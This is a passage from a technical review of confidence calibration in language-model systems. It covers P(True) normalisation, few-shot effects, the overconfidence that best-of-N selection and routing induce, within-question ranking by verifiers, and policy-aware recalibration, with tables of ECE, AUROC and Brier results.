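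| Model | P(True) | Normalised P(True) | Answer share | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.236 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.303 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.088 |

Normalising lowered the ECE of P(True) for all six models and raised its AUROC, for example from 0.644 to 0.729 for GPT-4.1. The combined method had a lower ECE than answer share in every row. Averaging in the answer share made the normalised confidence worse only for Qwen3-1.7B.

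For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, an answer share from 100 samples was hardly better than one from ten. It was still worse than the combined method, despite taking 7.6 times as much computation. This fits the earlier finding that extra samples cannot correct an answer share inflated by the model's repeated mistakes.

The results depend on access to token probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only written answers and written confidences, the combined method still had a lower ECE than answer share on both commercial models, but it ranked answers less well. For GPT-4.1, its AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.750 for answer share.

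The separate prompts are also important. A cheaper approach is to have the model list its best guesses with a confidence for each, all in one response. For Qwen3-8B, this had an ECE of 0.341, worse than plain P(True). Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that a model that sees all the candidates together can make the numbers add up by simple arithmetic, which hides the contradictions that the method relies on. Kadavath and colleagues did show the model several answers at once, but they asked for a verdict on only one of them. (Verifiers that see all the candidates at once come up again in the section on correcting confidence after selection.)

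### Few-shot examples for stated confidence

P(True) is a token probability, and solved examples may affect a written confidence differently. Yang and colleagues, who introduced capability calibration, tested this by adding three examples to a prompt that asks how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. The model writes this confidence before it answers, and the Brier score compares it with the model's accuracy over 100 responses.

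| Dataset and model | Accuracy | No examples | Three examples | Recalibrated, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Olmo-3-7B | 93.3% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b | 95.8% | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA, Olmo-3-7B | 48.8% | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.184 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.166 |
| TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b | 65.1% | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.081 |

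The examples improved the Brier score slightly for all three models on GSM8K and worsened it for all three on TriviaQA. This may be because the examples raised the stated confidence on both datasets, which would help on GSM8K, where the models are nearly always right, and hurt on TriviaQA, where they are often wrong. Comparing the mean confidence with and without examples would test this.

Recalibration with isotonic regression helped far more on TriviaQA, but it used 7,473 training questions for which the model's accuracy was known. Three examples cannot convey that much information. If each one shows a single right or wrong answer, they can suggest only success rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

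### A record of similar answers

Better-chosen examples can help a capable judge. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 models judge other models' answers to MMLU exam questions. For each new answer, the researchers put the judged model's five most similar past answers in the prompt, each marked right or wrong. The judge then stated its confidence in the new answer.

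| Judge | Model that answered | ECE without examples | ECE with five | AUROC without | AUROC with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.160 | 0.166 | 0.805 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.738 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.161 | 0.103 | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-32B | Gemma-3-27B | 0.166 | 0.119 | 0.725 | 0.796 |

The examples improved calibration and discrimination for the larger judge but not the smaller one. Xiao and colleagues also let the judge reason in writing when it had examples, which may explain some of the gain.

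These judges assessed other models, but the results probably apply to self-evaluation too, because Xiao and colleagues found that models have little advantage in judging their own answers. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict which answers from each model were right. Qwen was better at judging both its own answers and Llama's, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. This ability mattered less when the two models were given only the questions, and they were then about equally good at predicting either model's success.

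### Examples that show how to answer

In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia and colleagues compared 12 models using four kinds of prompt: a plain question, a request for an answer with a probability, a request to think step by step, and six solved questions followed by the new one. The solved questions showed the models how to answer a question, but not how to judge an answer. The confidence came from a separate model with 110 million parameters, which they trained on answers marked right or wrong. One version of it took as input the answers of a single language model, and another took those of several models together so that it could use their agreement.

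Xia and colleagues counted how often each prompt gave the best result across models, datasets and four measures of quality. With the separately trained confidence models, few-shot prompts gave the best result most often, but they did not always give the best calibration. The counts also do not measure how large the differences were. The table shows one of the single-model versions, applied to Gemma-2-27B's answers to questions people had typed into Google.

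| Prompt | ECE | Brier score | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.056 | 0.219 | 0.607 |
| Step by step | 0.051 | 0.228 | 0.650 |
| Six solved questions | 0.123 | 0.227 | 0.717 |

Selective accuracy here is the average accuracy as the system answers more and more of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about. It rises when confidence ranks the answers better, but also when more of the answers are right. Few-shot prompts generally made the models more accurate, so higher accuracy alone may explain some of their wins on this measure.

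Solved examples had a similarly mixed effect on the language models' own token probabilities. On the same questions, adding six solved examples to the prompt lowered Gemma-2-27B's ECE from 0.447 to 0.235, but also lowered its selective accuracy from 0.713 to 0.584. With the examples, the model's confidence was closer to its accuracy but less useful for choosing which answers to trust.

### Do examples teach the task, the scale or the base rate?

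Solved examples of judging could help a model in three ways. They could show it how to tell a right answer from a wrong one, how widely to spread its confidences, or merely the base rate, which is the share of answers that are right.

Information about the base rate, the share of answers that are right, can improve a model's calibration without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives three answers confidences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, based on a base rate of 50%. Adjusting for a base rate of 80% multiplies the odds of each answer by 4, because the prior odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1. The confidences become 0.73, 0.80 and 0.86. This can greatly reduce ECE, but AUROC does not change because the answers stay in the same order.

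Kadavath and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Half of the six fixed examples were true, which suggests a base rate of 0.5, and P(True) clustered near 0.5. The 20 examples were a random sample from the evaluation, so they probably reflected the real base rate, and with them calibration improved more than AUROC. But learning the scale would also leave the order of the answers unchanged, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

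An overall base rate cannot by itself explain the rise in AUROC for Xiao and colleagues' larger judge, but a base rate for similar questions could. If a model got four of the five most similar questions right, the judge can expect it to do well on the new one without being any better at checking the answer. Xiao and colleagues also trained some judges instead of prompting them, and those results suggest that several kinds of information matter. Accuracy rose when the judge saw the question as well as the base rate, again when it also saw the chosen answer, and further when it saw the full wording of the response.

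None of these experiments varies only the base rate, meaning the share of examples in which the proposed answer is right. A direct test would keep the same 20 example questions but change the proposed answers so that 4, 10 or 16 were right. If P(True) for a fixed set of new answers rose with that number, the model would be using the base rate. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tends to predict labels that are frequent in its prompt, which suggests that P(True) would rise, since "true" is also a label.

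Such a test would also need prompts of equal length, because unrelated text can affect confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence in the same partly finished reasoning was higher, on average, when the prompt contained additional context.

The distinction matters because a base rate learned from examples is right only for answers like those in the examples. In the first section's Australia example, a single response is right 60% of the time, and the winner of a vote among five responses is right 68% of the time. A judge that learned its base rate from single responses would start with too little confidence in answers that won a vote. Examples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers imply a base rate of 50%, whatever the model's real accuracy.

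## What happens to confidence when the highest-scoring answer is picked?

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N candidate answers. That answer's score is usually too high as a measure of confidence, even if the scores are calibrated for single answers, and the overestimate tends to grow with N.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, measured the effect of selection with a 9-billion-parameter verifier that estimates the probability that an answer is right. When they scored answers individually, 92% of those with a confidence of 80–90% were right. When they drew 32 candidates per question and kept only the highest-scoring one, 78% of the answers in that range were right. The same verifier was therefore underconfident in this range before selection and overconfident after it.

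The drop occurs for two reasons. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. A high maximum is also weaker evidence when many candidates could have reached it.

### Picking the maximum picks upward errors

Suppose 16 candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The highest score is then too high, because the candidate won through its error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give its size when quality and errors both follow a normal distribution:

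overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

The highest-scoring of N answers scores on average σκ above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. A fraction h² of this lead reflects higher quality and the rest is error, where h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality.

The table uses σ = 0.1 and assumes that half of the variance is noise.

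| Candidates | κ | Lead of the winner's score | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Selection still helps, because the chosen answer is better than a typical candidate. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, and going from 16 to 64 adds only about 0.03.

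The same effect appears whenever people report the best of several measurements. In an example from *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% take a 500-task test. On average, the higher of their two scores is about 1.2 percentage points above the true accuracy of the model that got it.

Hu and Tang tested the formula on models that rewrite their own instructions. The system scored four rewrites on a small test set, picked the best and checked it on separate questions. Across nine settings, the share of the winner's lead that was real differed from the predicted share by 0.064 on average. With 16 test questions, only 1–51% of the lead was real. Multiplying each winner's lead by an estimate of h² brought the average within 0.6 points of the truth, compared with 5.0 points before.

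Ordinary calibration makes the same correction. If half of a score's distance from the mean is noise, calibration removes that half. When all the candidates come from one population, the highest calibrated score is then right on average, however many candidates there are. So if best-of-N is still overconfident after perfect calibration on single answers, the other candidates' scores must contain information about the winner that its own score lacks. The most important such information is how hard the question is.

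### Why a pass means less when eight candidates try

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each candidate answer is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones. A verifier passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The system returns a random candidate from those that pass, or any candidate if none pass.

| | Right and passes | Wrong and passes | Share of passed answers that are right |
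|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.976 |
| Hard question | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.333 |

With one candidate per question, a passed answer is right with probability

(0.81 + 0.09) / (0.81 + 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.18) = 0.82.

With eight candidates, at least one passes on almost every easy question and on 92% of the hard ones (1 − 0.73⁸). A passed answer is now right with probability

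(1.00 × 0.976 + 0.92 × 0.333) / (1.00 + 0.92) = 0.67.

These figures agree with an exact formula that Iyengar (2026) derives in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. For a given question, let s be the probability that a candidate passes, and a the probability that it both passes and is right. With N candidates, the chance of returning an answer that passed and is right is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). The next table shows how this chance changes with N.

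| Candidates | Passed answers that come from hard questions | Passed answers that are right | All returned answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 82% | 50% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 56% |
| 4 | 42% | 71% | 61% |
| 8 | 48% | 67% | 64% |
| No limit | 50% | 65% | 65% |

At every N, a passed answer is right 97.6% of the time on an easy question and 33.3% of the time on a hard one. Only the mix of easy and hard questions among the passed answers changes with N. A single candidate rarely passes on a hard question, so a pass suggests that the question is easy. With eight candidates, at least one usually passes on either kind of question, so a pass is little evidence that the question is easy.

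Best-of-N therefore worsens calibration even as it improves accuracy. At N = 8, overall accuracy rises from 50% to 64%, but someone who learned from single answers that an answer that passes is correct 82% of the time would be overconfident by about 15 points.

### Accuracy at a fixed score

Zhuang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for scores that can take any value. They describe each question by how easy it is, θ, and make three assumptions:

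- Once θ is fixed, the candidates are independent and have the same distribution of scores and correctness.
- A candidate with a given score is at least as likely to be right on an easier question.
- For any score s, a candidate on an easier question is at most as likely to score below s.

Under these assumptions, the accuracy of returned answers with a given score cannot rise as N grows. If the scores are calibrated for single answers, best-of-N selection keeps them calibrated or makes them overconfident.

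The proof looks at which questions produce a winner with score s. One candidate must score s, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. If h(θ) is the frequency of questions with ease θ, f(s|θ) is the density of scores at s, and F(s|θ) is the chance of scoring below s, these questions count in proportion to

h(θ) × f(s|θ) × F(s|θ)^(N−1).

Adding a candidate multiplies this weight by F(s|θ), which is smaller for easier questions. As candidates are added, a larger share of the winners with score s therefore comes from hard questions, where that score is less reliable, so the average accuracy of these winners cannot rise.

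For example, suppose 90% of single answers with a score of 0.9 come from easy questions, where they are right 95% of the time. The other 10% come from hard questions, where they are right 45% of the time. The score is calibrated, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. Now suppose each extra candidate has a 40% chance of scoring below 0.9 on an easy question and a 90% chance on a hard one. If the highest score is 0.9, each extra candidate multiplies the odds that the question is easy by 4/9.

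| Candidates | Winners at 0.9 that come from easy questions | Accuracy at a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 26% | 0.58 |

A winning score of only 0.9 among five candidates is a sign that the question is hard, because on an easy question one of the other four would probably have scored higher.

### Do the assumptions hold?

For a given question, candidate answers sampled separately from one model are independent. The other two assumptions are harder to satisfy, because a single ranking of questions by ease has to be correct at every score.

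Zhuang and colleagues checked whether a given score is more reliable on easier questions, using the average score of the competing candidates as a stand-in for ease. Among answers that the 9B verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 75.6% were right on the hardest group of questions, 93.4% on the middle group and 98.3% on the easiest. This fits the assumption but does not prove it, because a verifier's average score is an imperfect measure of ease. The result does show directly that the other candidates' scores contain information that the winner's own score lacks.

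Scores also tend to be higher on easier questions. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.59 between a task's average verifier score and how often the model solved it. However, this correlation doesn't show that the ordering holds at every score, as the theorem requires.

Trick questions can break that ordering because they are hard but have a tempting wrong answer that the verifier usually scores above 0.9. In the last example, suppose the 10% of answers with low accuracy come from trick questions, where another candidate scores below 0.9 only 30% of the time, compared with 60% on ordinary questions. With three candidates, accuracy at a score of 0.9 rises from 0.90 to 0.94, because on most trick questions a tempting wrong answer now scores higher and is picked instead, which moves the overconfidence to scores above 0.9.

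Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language model judges. The pass-or-fail example above assumes that the verifier makes mistakes at the same rate on every question, but real judges' accuracy depends on the difficulty of the task.

### How large the effect is in practice

The predicted pattern is very regular, even where the assumptions are doubtful. Zhuang and colleagues tested nine verifiers. Five were decision models, which are trained to give a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning, and four were chat models. The questions were mostly arithmetic problems and reasoning tasks. They first calibrated each verifier on single answers, then used it to select among candidates from several answering models.

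With 16 candidates, the returned answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 combinations of answering model and verifier. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. For five verifiers on datasets not used for calibration, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points with 2 to 32 candidates. A change of dataset can cause overconfidence by itself, but it would not explain why the gap grows with the number of candidates.

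The verifiers had already been calibrated on single answers, so a simple excess of upward errors cannot explain most of this. The shift towards hard questions explains it better and fits the large differences between the three groups of questions above. Zhuang and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

### When selection is harmless

Selection keeps confidence calibrated if the confidence already accounts for everything that decides which answer is returned. Let q be an answer's confidence and T all the other information that the selection uses. Zhuang and colleagues state that if answers with confidence q are right a fraction q of the time whatever T is, then any selection based on q and T leaves them calibrated. This is because, for each value of T, the answers with confidence q have accuracy q, so any mixture of these groups does too.

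Returning a random candidate is harmless by this rule, because the choice doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Discarding single answers whose confidence q is low is also harmless, because the decision depends only on q. Picking the most confident answer from 16 unrelated questions is harmless too if the confidences are calibrated, because the other 15 scores carry no information about the chosen question. Picking from 16 answers to the same question is different, because the other 15 scores indicate how hard that question is.

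In the pass-or-fail example, the confidence doesn't take into account how many candidates passed. If six of the eight pass, the question is almost certainly easy, and an answer that passed is right 96% of the time. If only three pass, the question is almost certainly hard, and an answer that passed is right 35% of the time. A confidence that used this count would be calibrated, whereas the average of 67% is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

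In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that reads all the candidates together. They compared it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the answering model's internal state, and with a version of the verifier's network that reads one candidate at a time. The table shows the results for the selected answers on MATH, a set of competition problems. The Brier scores appear to count each error twice, once for "right" and once for "wrong", so they can be compared only with each other.

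| Verifier | Accuracy, N = 4 | Accuracy, N = 64 | Brier score, N = 4 | Brier score, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, one candidate | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.300 | 0.380 |
| Same network, one candidate | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.332 | 0.442 |
| All candidates together | 0.722 | 0.761 | 0.301 | 0.297 |

With the two verifiers that saw one candidate at a time, accuracy rose but the Brier score worsened, so the confidence estimates must have become worse. Reading all the candidates together prevented this on MATH, but on AMC12, a harder competition, the same method's Brier score worsened from 0.348 to 0.410.

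### Ranking questions and ranking answers

A verifier can be well calibrated, have a high AUROC and still be useless for choosing among answers to one question. Take the easy and hard questions from the earlier example, and suppose a verifier gives every answer to an easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to a hard one a score of 0.1. It is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90,

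because most right answers come from easy questions and most wrong ones from hard questions. But all the candidates for any one question tie, so best-of-N picks at random and accuracy stays at 50%.

AUROC compares the confidence of right and wrong answers in pairs. Nearly all of these pairs come from different questions, but best-of-N depends on the pairs that share a question. To measure how well confidence ranks those pairs, researchers compute a within-question AUROC, using only questions with both right and wrong answers.

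Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe to predict whether an answer was right from the model's internal state just before it gave the answer. On TriviaQA, the probe had an ECE of 0.015 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. But the probe was weak at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, with a within-question AUROC of only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. On the four datasets, within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 below overall AUROC. Returning the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as majority voting, and far less accurate than choosing a right answer whenever one was available.

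The internal state mostly showed whether the model knew the subject. This helps in deciding whether to trust the model on a question, but it can't distinguish between answers to that question because the information is the same for all of them.

Judges of general answer quality have the same weakness. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores. Picking the response it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

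Ties made this worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg instead had the judge compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. So the judge could often tell which response was better even when its separate scores did not show it. The set included some pairs with a deliberately bad response, which makes both percentages look better than they would on ordinary pairs.

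The gap is not always so wide. Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.75 within tasks and 0.79 overall for a verifier of software repairs.

Weak ranking within questions also explains why calibration on single answers leaves the winner overconfident. Suppose 60% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between questions, 10% from real differences between answers to the same question, and 30% from noise. Over all answers, 70% of the variance is real, so calibration keeps 70% of a score's distance from the overall mean. Among answers to one question, the differences between questions drop out and 10 of the remaining 40 points are real, so calibration should keep only 25% of a score's distance from that question's mean.

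When the highest-scoring of 16 candidate answers is picked, its score is on average 0.112 above the mean for its question. Calibration reduces this gap to 0.078, but the picked answer's probability of being correct is only 0.028 above the mean. Its confidence is therefore still 0.05 too high, even though the scores are now perfectly calibrated for single answers.

### When more candidates lower accuracy

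As the number of candidates N grows, the returned answers come increasingly from the top of the score range. Iyengar proves that if scores fall into a fixed set of levels, accuracy on a question approaches the accuracy at the highest level any candidate can reach. If wrong answers are common at that level, drawing more candidates eventually lowers accuracy.

ECE can easily be low even when this problem exists. Suppose 1% of candidates are wrong answers that the verifier scores at 0.99, and all other answers have lower, perfectly calibrated scores. The ECE for single answers is only about 0.01. But with 64 candidates, at least one of these wrong answers appears 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴), and best-of-N then returns one.

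*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case outside language models, in which a predictive model is accurate and calibrated on past data and the outcomes contain no noise. The option that the model ranks best is still worth nothing, because the search for the best prediction leads to a region where the model is wrong. Testing on separate data of the same kind doesn't help, because those data also contain few cases from that region.

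The effect is milder with real verifiers. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) used five kinds of score to select among up to 32 candidate solutions to each grade-school mathematics problem. For several of the scores, accuracy peaked at a small number of candidates and then fell. With Qwen3-4B, selection by a probe was most accurate with two candidates and 3.3 percentage points less accurate with 32. With Qwen3.5-4B, selection by a probe kept improving up to 32 candidates and gained 7.7 points. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the exact peaks are unreliable.

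Kim and colleagues found a similar decline on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench. Their network that read one candidate at a time dropped in accuracy from 0.490 with 16 candidates to 0.463 with 64, while the version that read them all improved from 0.515 to 0.537.

### Selectors that reward high reported confidence

Some systems use the answering model's own confidence as the selection score. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025), the score measures how strongly the model favours some tokens over others, averaged over the response. Kang and colleagues found that a few responses with misleadingly high certainty could distort the choice. On mathematics problems with clear final answers, picking the most certain response was less accurate than majority voting over the same number of samples.

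If confidence varies for reasons unrelated to correctness, picking the most confident response raises the reported confidence but not the accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question, and its reported confidence varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 from one response to the next. The average confidence is 0.6, which matches the model's accuracy. The expected highest value is 0.72 with four responses and 0.78 with 16, but the returned answer is still right 60% of the time. As the number of responses grows, the reported confidence approaches 0.8, the highest value the model gives.

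*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) proves a more general result for systems that let a model act without human approval when its confidence reaches a threshold. The result covers questions on which the model's true chance of success is below that threshold. Among the answers that qualify, a selector that never prefers a lower confidence to a higher one cannot reduce the average squared gap between confidence and the true chance. If the selector always picks the highest confidence, the gap grows with N.

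Even a selector that penalises miscalibration can favour inflated confidence if it also gives a bonus for reaching a confidence threshold. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.5 raises the expected squared error by (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. If the bonus is worth more than 0.04, reporting 0.7 gets a better expected score than reporting 0.5. Going above 0.7 increases the expected error further without increasing the bonus, so the selected confidences should cluster at or just above the threshold.

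Lovén and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and coding. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. With 32 candidates, the largest bonus made the Brier score 41% worse than no bonus. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below the threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% of single answers. The overall results were the same for two other open models.

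Without the bonus, best-of-32 improved the Brier score from about 0.55 to 0.27. This does not contradict the results of Zhuang and colleagues, because the selector in this experiment had a label for whether each answer was right, which no real system has when it selects an answer. It could choose a right answer with high confidence or, if all the answers were wrong, the one with the lowest confidence.

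The researchers also tried a selector that did not use the outcomes. Instead of the squared error, it minimized r(1 − r), where r is the reported confidence. This quantity shrinks as r approaches 0 or 1. With 32 candidates, the selected answers had a mean confidence of 0.958 and a Brier score of 0.603, which was worse than for single answers. Choosing at random from the same candidates gave about the same Brier score as single answers, so the score worsened because the selector preferred extreme confidence, not because more responses were drawn.

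## How can confidence be corrected after selection or routing?

Best-of-N makes calibrated scores overconfident because a high score is weaker evidence when many candidates could have reached it. Systems also select among questions. When confidence is low, a system can abstain and leave the question to a person, or route it to longer reasoning or a larger model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) credits FrugalGPT with popularising the cascade, in which a cheap model answers most questions and a stronger model takes the hard ones.

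### Abstaining when confidence is low

As the previous section explained, discarding low-confidence answers preserves calibration if the confidence is calibrated and nothing else affects the decision. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection if and only if, among items with the same score, those kept are right as often as those discarded.

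If confidence is miscalibrated, applying a threshold can reveal calibration errors that cancel out when all answers are averaged. The invented model in the first section had a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.73, so it was overconfident by 2 points overall. If a system accepts only the answers with a confidence of 0.90, their accuracy is 0.70 and the overconfidence grows to 20 points.

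Recalibrating before setting the threshold avoids this. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examines systems in which several language models discuss a question. Across 23,391 proposed answers, mean stated confidence was 0.790 but accuracy was 0.518. After isotonic regression, only 14% of held-out answers had a confidence of 0.7 or more, and 91% of those were right.

Zollo and colleagues tested BASC, their method based on agreement between pairs of responses, at abstention rates from 5% to 90%. BASC's mean confidence was much closer to accuracy than that of the alternatives they tested, for both accepted and rejected answers.

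### Routing on a second score

The confidence used for routing often differs from the confidence the system finally reports. AutoThink, a decision model built by Zhuang and colleagues, first gives each option a probability without reasoning. If the highest is at least 0.9, it returns that option. Otherwise it reasons in writing, computes new probabilities and averages them with the first ones, weighting the new ones 0.75 and the first ones 0.25. On 7,800 decisions whose answers a program can check, the 27-billion-parameter version answered 39% directly, with 96% accuracy. On the rest, reasoning and averaging raised accuracy from 57% to 93%.

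A model's confidence after reasoning can be calibrated across all questions but miscalibrated on the questions a system routes to reasoning. Suppose a model reasons about every question, and 80% of its answers with a final confidence of 0.8 are correct. Among the questions the system would route to reasoning, the share of these answers that are correct may be higher or lower than 80%.

| Confidence before reasoning | Share of these answers | Accuracy |
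|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 50% | 0.90 |
| Below 0.9 | 50% | 0.70 |

Suppose a model reasons before giving its final confidence, and that confidence is 0.8 for two groups of answers. In the first group, its confidence before reasoning was at least 0.9, and in the second it was lower. Together the answers are right 80% of the time, so the final confidence is calibrated. But a system that reasons only when the first confidence is below 0.9 produces only the second group, which is right 70% of the time, so a confidence of 0.8 is 10 points too high.

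Zhuang and colleagues prove a general version. Let u be the confidence before reasoning and q the confidence afterwards, and suppose the system reasons when u is below a threshold t. If accuracy among answers with the same q never falls as u rises, then at every q

accuracy when u < t ≤ accuracy over all answers ≤ accuracy when u ≥ t.

The outer terms average the same increasing function of u, one over low values and the other over high values. If accuracy falls as u rises, the inequalities reverse. A calibrated q stays calibrated on the routed questions only if, at each value of q, accuracy is the same on both sides of the threshold.

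For 11 of the 12 models that Zhuang and colleagues tested, routed answers were less accurate than other answers with the same reported confidence. The direction of the effect depended on the task. On a long calculation, for example, a low first confidence may mean only that the model needs to work out the problem, which it then does by reasoning.

### Calibrating the answers that the system returns

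The general remedy is to run the whole system on labelled questions and calibrate its confidence in the answers it returns. In the earlier example of a verifier that passes or fails each candidate, this would lower the confidence in a passed answer from 0.82 to 0.67 when there are eight candidates. That correction is right on average only for eight candidates; with two, the correct value is 0.77.

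Zhuang and colleagues' policy-aware calibration also uses the information that determined the selection. For routing, they group labelled answers by first confidence and fit a separate isotonic regression in each group. In the example above, an answer with a final confidence of 0.8 would be corrected to either 0.9 or 0.7, depending on its group, and both values would be calibrated.

For best-of-N, the method has two steps:

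1. Fit a logistic model that predicts whether the returned answer is right from its reported confidence q, the mean score m of the candidates, N and ln N.
2. Apply isotonic regression to the logistic model's predictions.

The mean score matters because it indicates how hard the question is. Suppose the fitted log-odds of a right answer are −2 + 3q + 3m − 0.4 ln N, with invented coefficients and none for N itself. For two winners that both scored 0.9 among 16 candidates, the logistic model gives

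m = 0.85: log-odds of 2.14, or a confidence of 0.89

m = 0.40: log-odds of 0.79, or a confidence of 0.69

The second winner stands out from weak competitors, so its score is more likely to be an overestimate. The map takes the number of candidates, N, as an input, so it can work for different values of N. Zhuang and colleagues fitted it with 1, 4 and 16 candidates and tested it with 2 to 32.

Across 184 settings, mean confidence minus accuracy ranged from −11.7 to +20.5 percentage points with ordinary calibration on single answers, and from −2.7 to +2.1 with policy-aware calibration. The table gives the main results for each kind of system.

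| System | Ordinary calibration | Policy-aware calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
| Reasoning when confidence is low | Up to +16 on routed answers | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Cascade to a larger model | +2.3 to +8.4 on routed answers | −0.6 to +0.5 |
| Best-of-N, then reasoning | +2.1 to +7.3 at the largest N | −1.4 to +0.7 |

These figures compare averages, so overconfidence at some confidence levels could cancel underconfidence at others. The method also needs labelled questions similar to those the system will face. When Zhuang and colleagues applied their fitted maps to unseen datasets, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained. The correction was also less complete on public records of another developer's system, where a fast model plays the video game Doom and passes uncertain decisions to a reasoning model. The gaps on passed decisions ranged from −10.7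 to +18.1 points before correction and from −7.4 to +4.4 points after it.

### The same correction in an advertising system

Somani and colleagues tested the simpler form of this remedy, calibrating only on the surviving items, in a Microsoft system that ranks advertisements. A model scores how likely an advertisement is to be relevant to a search. Filters then remove some advertisements, and the rest enter an auction that uses the scores. The researchers judge relevance by a written standard, not by clicks, so they can measure calibration even for advertisements that nobody sees. The table shows the ECE in two regions.

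| Stage | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| After filtering, original scores | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| After filtering, recalibrated scores | 0.031 | 0.023 |

After filtering, the original scores were 7.3 and 7.8 points too high on average, although the model had not changed. Somani and colleagues split this gap into three parts: error already present in the model's output, a change in the mix of high and low scores, and a change among advertisements with similar scores. The third part accounted for 7.5 points in one region and 7.0 in the other. Recalibrating the model's output could not have removed this third part, because it arose only when the filters used information missing from the score.

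The researchers therefore fitted an isotonic regression to about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filters. In a 20-day live test, the corrected scores reduced ad coverage by 3.1% and 9.2%, mainly by removing irrelevant ads. The click rate rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and revenue did not change significantly.

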